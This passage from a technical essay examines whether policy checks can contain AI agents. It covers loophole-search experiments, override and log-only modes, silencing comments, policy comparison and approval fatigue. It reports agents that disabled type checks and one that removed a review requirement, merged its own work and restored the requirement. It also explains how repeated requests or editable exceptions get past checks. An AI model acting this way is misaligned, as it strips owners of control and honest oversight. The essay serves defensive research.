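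The model was an open one from 2025 with 30 billion parameters. It wrote plans for someone subject to the rules, and a second model simulated the results. Nobody told the first model to look for loopholes. It received no reward for a plan that violated any fix added so far. Otherwise, a better simulated outcome earned a higher reward. Each time the model exploited a gap, the system added a fix to the rules and training continued.

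Liu and colleagues compared this training with three ways of searching that leave the model unchanged. All four used the same number of attempts.

| Method | Share of the historical loopholes found |
|---|---|
| Training on the results | 61.3% |
| Independent attempts | 53.8% |
| Combining and varying earlier prompts | 53.4% |
| Repeated attempts with the growing list of fixes | 42.8% |

Independent attempts, which the simple formula describes, found more than half of the loopholes. The unchanged model found fewer when it was shown the fixes and tried again, which fits the evidence that a model's retries resemble one another. Training the model worked best, but not by a wide margin.

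According to Liu and colleagues, fixes written by language models often closed only the obvious version of a loophole, and each new fix redirected the search towards subtler ones. The formula predicts this as long as some loopholes remain, because each fix lowers *e* without bringing it to zero.

The comparison with policy-as-code is loose because regulations in ordinary language leave far more room for interpretation than a Cedar rule. Language models also judged both the outcomes and the matches with historical loopholes, though the judge of matches agreed with human reviewers on 93 of 100 examples. The historical loopholes appear in news reports and public documents, so the model may have memorized some of them. Partly for this reason, Liu and colleagues included invented rule systems, and the trained model found loopholes there too.

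*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, when asked to cheat in a simulated game, produced five ways to do so, and all five passed the program meant to screen its code for dangerous operations. That program was a small research tool, not hardened the way a company might harden its production rules.

No public study appears to have let a capable agent search for loopholes in a policy set that a company uses in production. Companies may have run such tests privately, and they have good reasons not to publish the results. A useful experiment would need a way to check whether the rule's purpose was met without relying on the rule itself. For the reports bucket, the experimenters could set up an isolated copy of the system and try to read a report from outside it. The experiment would also have to record how many configurations the agent tried, and compare an agent whose only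 goal is to finish its task with one that has a reason to get past the rule.

Even if testers examine *n* independent passing configurations and find that none defeats the rule's purpose, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that *e* is below about 3/*n*. After 3,000 such configurations, *e* could still be 0.1%, and an agent that makes another 1,000 attempts would then have a 63% chance of hitting a loophole. To reduce that chance below 1%, the testers would need to examine about 300,000 configurations without finding a loophole. They would also have to assume that the agent they want to contain tries the same kinds of configuration as the one they tested, and a stronger model, or the same model after more training, may not.

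## Who can change the rules, grant exceptions or turn the check off

An agent that can relax a rule doesn't need to look for loopholes in it. Under premise 2 of the containment argument, the agent cannot change the check or its rules. But every organisation needs some way to relax its checks, because rules contain mistakes and emergencies happen. Whether the premise is true depends on who can relax the checks and whether the agent can use any of their accounts.

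A check that the agent has no permission to change can work well. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, gave three coding agents tasks in which a forbidden action was a tempting shortcut. A filter between the agents and a simulated service blocked forbidden requests and logged them. Agents made 11 such requests, spread over 5 of 90 steps, and the filter stopped them all. After its first requests were blocked, one agent listed the machine's running programs, which included the filter, but its later requests failed too. Without the filter, forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of 45 runs.

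These numbers are small, and the experiment was not designed to test whether an agent could disable the filter. The experiment also shows how easily an owner can give an agent more access than intended. Dhuri's software accidentally exposed access keys for four AI companies to every agent, and one agent printed them all, though no agent used another company's key.

### Enforcement levels, modes and overrides

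In Sentinel, HashiCorp's policy language, each policy has an enforcement level. If a plan fails an advisory policy, the user gets a warning and the run continues. A soft-mandatory policy stops the run unless an authorised person overrides it, and a hard-mandatory policy stops it until someone fixes the problem. HashiCorp's *Enforcement Levels* explains that administrators set the level separately from the policy's text, and that the default is advisory. A correctly written rule against public buckets would therefore only produce a warning if a company left it at the default level.

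According to HashiCorp's *Manage policies and policy sets in HCP Terraform*, an administrator of the hosted service can make even "hard mandatory" policies overridable, because an option to allow overrides for a whole policy set takes precedence over the level of each policy in it. An administrator can also exclude a project from the set. The service's OPA policies have only two levels, and anyone with the override permission can override the stricter one. An auditor therefore has to check these settings as well as the bucket rule to find out whether the rule is binding.

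AWS's tool gateway can run in enforcing mode, which blocks the calls that the rules deny, or in log-only mode, which records each decision but lets the call through. AWS's *Policy Overview* describes log-only mode as useful for testing. Cedar's default deny offers no protection in this mode, and a denial in the log does not mean that the gateway blocked the call.

A human override is usually a narrower exception. According to older HashiCorp documentation, overriding a failed policy lets one run continue and doesn't affect future runs. The override also leaves a record of who made it. An agent can't override a failed policy unless its account has the override permission, but a company that gives its agent an administrator's credentials for convenience also gives it that permission.

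| How the check is relaxed | Who controls it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory level in Terraform | Whoever deploys the policy | Until someone raises the level |
| Log-only mode in AWS's gateway | Whoever administers the gateway | Until someone changes the mode |
| Override of a failed Terraform run | Users with the override permission | One run |
| Comment that silences a scanner's warning | Anyone who can edit the file | Until someone deletes the comment |

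### Exceptions in the files an agent edits

The last row of the table differs from the others. Many scanners let engineers silence a warning with a comment next to the code that caused it, so an agent that edits the file can silence warnings too. The feature is reasonable for human engineers, because scanners raise false alarms and the engineer who wrote the code often knows why a warning is wrong.

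Suppose the company with the quarterly reports uses a scanner that accepts such comments in Terraform files. An agent could then submit a single change that makes the bucket public and exempts it from the rule. Premise 2 would be false even if the agent had no access to the policy file and no override permission.

The check blocks only those denied actions that have no exception. If the exceptions are in the agent's own files, the agent can exempt any action, so the rules no longer limit what it can do. The agent cannot grant itself an exception if they are in a list that only the owner can edit, but it can still ask for one.

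Some systems let an agent silence warnings by design. *CodeCureAgent* (Joos, Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025) presents an agent that examines each warning from SonarQube, a widely used code scanner. The agent repairs the code if it judges the warning to be correct and silences the warning if not. In one example from the paper, SonarQube reported an unused field, and its documentation advised deleting it. Another tool was using the field to generate code, so deleting it would have broken the program. A later version of SonarQube no longer raises that false alarm.

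Joos and colleagues tested the agent on 1,000 warnings from 106 Java projects. It judged 304 of them to be false alarms. The researchers then checked 291 of the agent's verdicts by hand, one for each of the scanner's rules that occurred in the projects, and found that 267 (91.8%) were correct. The agent was much better at recognising real problems than false alarms:

| The agent's verdict | Checked by hand | Correct |
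|---|---|---|
| Real problem, to be repaired | 191 | 186 (97.4%) |
| False alarm, to be silenced | 100 | 81 (81.0%) |

So 19 of the 100 warnings the agent dismissed deserved attention. The agent used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, and a current model would probably make fewer mistakes. Only about 3% of the 1,000 warnings concerned security, so the test also provides little evidence about the warnings that matter most for containment.

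CodeCureAgent accepts a change if the program still builds, the warning is gone with no new ones, and the tests pass. These checks can catch a bad repair, but they can hardly catch a wrongly silenced warning, because the comment that silences it leaves the program's behaviour unchanged. Joos and colleagues see this as an advantage, since a wrong verdict usually leads to a missed repair rather than a broken program. But for an owner who relies on the scanner to keep something out, a missed repair is worse than a broken program.

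SonarQube allows exceptions through either a comment that silences every warning on one line or an annotation that silences one rule throughout a larger block of code. The annotation may also hide problems in code added to the block later, so Joos and colleagues instructed their agent to prefer the comment.

*AgenticTyper* (2026) describes a way to keep exceptions to a check visible. Its agents add type information to old code so that a program can check that each part receives the kind of data it expects. When an agent can't resolve an error without changing what the code does, it silences the error. It then marks the error for human review if the bug is real, or writes an explanation if the code is valid.

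### How often agents weaken checks unasked

Nobody appears to have published a rate for silencing comments alone. The closest figure comes from *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study of 8,600 real coding sessions by the research group Transluce. Language models judged whether the agent had weakened a check or review of its own work without the user's permission. They found severe (blatant or consequential) cases in 1.9% of the sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection.

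That figure includes skipped reviews and loosened tests as well as silenced warnings. One user's sessions, which had unusually detailed review rules, supplied almost half of the severe cases. But many sessions had no check to weaken, so the rate among sessions with a check must be higher. The developers had all agreed to publish their sessions, and *SWE-chat* (2026) cautions that these early adopters may not be typical.

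In one session, the agent turned off type checking for the test files in two directories. In its written reasoning, it considered fixing all the errors, then chose the quicker option. In another session, a project required an approving review before anyone could merge changes into its main branch. The agent removed that requirement, merged its own work and put the requirement back. The rule was sound, but the agent's account had permission to edit it. An owner can prevent a repeat by withdrawing that permission.

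*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* attributes many severe cases to overeagerness. Agents often reasoned that skipping a check was "pragmatic" because the change was small. So an owner can't rely on premise 2 just because the agent has no hostile aim.

Owners can also configure some scanners to ignore silencing comments. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (2026) compares AI tools that search code for security flaws. One tool ran its scanner with the comments enabled, and its reports did not show how many findings the comments had removed. Another ran the same scanner with the comments disabled. Disabling them prevents an agent from using them to hide findings but brings back the false alarms, so the company also needs a list of exceptions that the agent cannot edit.

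The files that start the checks need the same protection. In *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations*, Ghaleb (2026) studied 8,031 sets of changes that agents had proposed to public projects. Files that control automated building, testing and deployment made up 3.25% of the agents' changes, and projects accepted about 68% of the proposals that included such a file. Builds succeeded about as often after these changes as after others. This is somewhat reassuring about ordinary work, but a build can also succeed because a change removed one of its checks.

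*Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) recommends that projects name owners for such files and turn off automatic merging for any change that touches them. The policy files need an owner too. HashiCorp's hosted service can load policies from a shared repository and starts using a new version as soon as somebody pushes one, so anyone who can push to that repository can change the rules.

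### Comparing the old policy with the new one

An owner who reviews a change to a policy needs to know what the change newly allows, which is often hard to tell from the text. Policy comparison works this out automatically. If *P* is the formula for the old policy and *P*′ the formula for the new one, a solver looks for two kinds of request:

- one that satisfies *P*′ ∧ ¬*P*, which only the new policy allows
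- one that satisfies *P* ∧ ¬*P*′, which only the old policy allows

The old and new policies are equivalent if they allow exactly the same requests. The new policy is more permissive if it allows everything the old one did and more, and stricter if it allows only some of what the old one did. A change can also do both, allowing some requests that the old policy denied and denying others that it allowed.

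The discount rule from AWS, with its added condition, shows how this works. In simplified notation, the edit changes only the last line:

```
old:  allow discount  if quantity >= 50
      unless limited edition

new:  allow discount  if quantity >= 50
      unless limited edition and quantity > 200
```

The edit looks stricter but narrows the exception:

| Order | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
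| 73 ordinary items | Allowed | Allowed |
| 30 limited-edition items | Refused | Refused |
| 73 limited-edition items | Refused | **Allowed** |
| 250 limited-edition items | Refused | Refused |

Let *q* be the quantity and *L* mean that the order includes a limited edition. Then *P* is (*q* ≥ 50) ∧ ¬*L*, and *P*′ is (*q* ≥ 50) ∧ ¬(*L* ∧ *q* > 200). The first search simplifies to

*L* ∧ (50 ≤ *q* ≤ 200)

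An order for 73 limited-edition items satisfies this. The second search finds nothing because it requires an order that both includes and does not include a limited edition. AWS's tool therefore reports the discount rule as more permissive and the refund rule, which the edit did not change, as equivalent.

The comparison doesn't show whether the shop wanted this. The shop may have too many limited editions in stock and be glad to discount them, or someone may have made a mistake while trying to tighten the rule. But with the comparison, a sales manager can decide whether orders for 50 to 200 limited-edition items should get the discount without having to work through the nested conditions.

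A company could use a solver to compare an agent's proposed rule changes with the current policy, accept those that are equivalent or stricter, and send the rest to a person. A series of small changes might each look reasonable to that person but together allow too much, so it helps to also compare every version with a fixed requirement. The solver compares only the policy's text, so it finds no difference if somebody switches the gateway to log-only mode or makes a policy advisory.

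### Agents that write policies

Zheng and colleagues, who built the kernel-level monitor ActPlane, make a good case for letting an agent write rules for itself, though doing so may seem reckless. They argue that the agent often has information needed to write the rule. An instruction such as "run the full test suite before committing" cannot become an enforceable rule until someone works out which command runs the tests, and an agent working on the project has usually found that out.

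One study examined the instructions that 64 software projects give their agents. Of the 1,127 instructions that a program could check in principle, only 26.4% named every command and file they referred to. Another 64.2% depended on facts about the project, and 9.4% depended on the task. Using a model to translate instructions into ActPlane's rules was also cheaper, at about 3 cents each compared with an estimated $11 for a software engineer. The translations contained errors, as did those in other studies.

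The safeguard is that ActPlane lets an agent's rules only tighten the owner's. An action has to satisfy both sets, so

permitted = permitted by the owner ∩ permitted by the agent's rules

The rules an agent writes can never allow it more than the owner permits. If an attacker takes over the agent, the worst outcome at this level is that the agent's own rules are gone and only the owner's remain. An agent's rules apply only to itself and the agents it starts, so it can't use them to block the work of others.

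Adding a rule can weaken an owner's rule that has an exception. Suppose the owner forbids an operation unless the data carries a label that marks it as approved. An agent that could define how data gets that label could satisfy the exception itself, so ActPlane rejects additions that would create such labels. Cedar allows a simpler safeguard because a forbid always overrides a permit. If a company lets an agent add forbids but not permits, the agent's additions can never widen access.

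Only the owner's rules help contain the agent. Zheng and colleagues say the rules an agent adds while it works are meant to help a cooperative agent that makes mistakes. But the rules that most need the agent's knowledge are also the ones it would be writing for itself. A separate model can write them before the agent starts, as in the test with 361 office and personal-assistant tasks, and ActPlane then treats them as the owner's. The owner must then trust that model instead of the agent, or review its rules.

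### Approval fatigue and pressure to switch checks off

Most of these safeguards ultimately rely on a person to approve an override, a new exception or a wider policy. People who get too many requests may stop examining them properly, which AWS calls approval fatigue.

*AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) examined reviews of 2,870 changes to the instruction files that guide coding agents. Human reviewers gave rubber-stamp approvals in 18.9% of their reviews, though the study does not establish that fatigue was the cause. Instruction files are not access policies, but no compiler or test can determine whether a new line in either is what the owner wanted.

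Having another AI approve changes does not yet solve the problem. In the same study, 39.5% of AI reviews described the change without judging it. The strongest agents found at most 3.9% of the 1,962 concerns in a benchmark that the researchers had validated by hand. They mostly missed concerns that only people had raised, such as outdated or unjustified content. Yet projects already rely heavily on such reviews. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 57.6% of agents' proposed changes with a recorded review had been reviewed only by agents, although people may have looked at some of these without leaving a comment.

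Tired reviewers are a bigger problem when an agent is searching for loopholes. If a reviewer wrongly approves 1% of harmful requests and each decision is independent, an agent that submits 100 of them has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. An attentive reviewer would notice the repetition and become suspicious. A company can reduce this risk by limiting how often an agent may ask and by showing the reviewer which of the agent's requests were already refused.

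Rules that block useful work lead to more requests. Mondl and colleagues warn that such rules also give people a reason to remove the check. They report from field tests that people who write rules for high-stakes settings tend to make them too restrictive, to reduce risk. Removing the check is worse for containment than granting a narrow exception, because it lifts every rule at once.

Users may also come to accept an agent's shortcuts. In one session Transluce studied, an agent repeatedly merged its work by overriding the project's protections, and the user just asked it to commit more changes. The researchers could not tell whether the user had missed the overrides or found them convenient.
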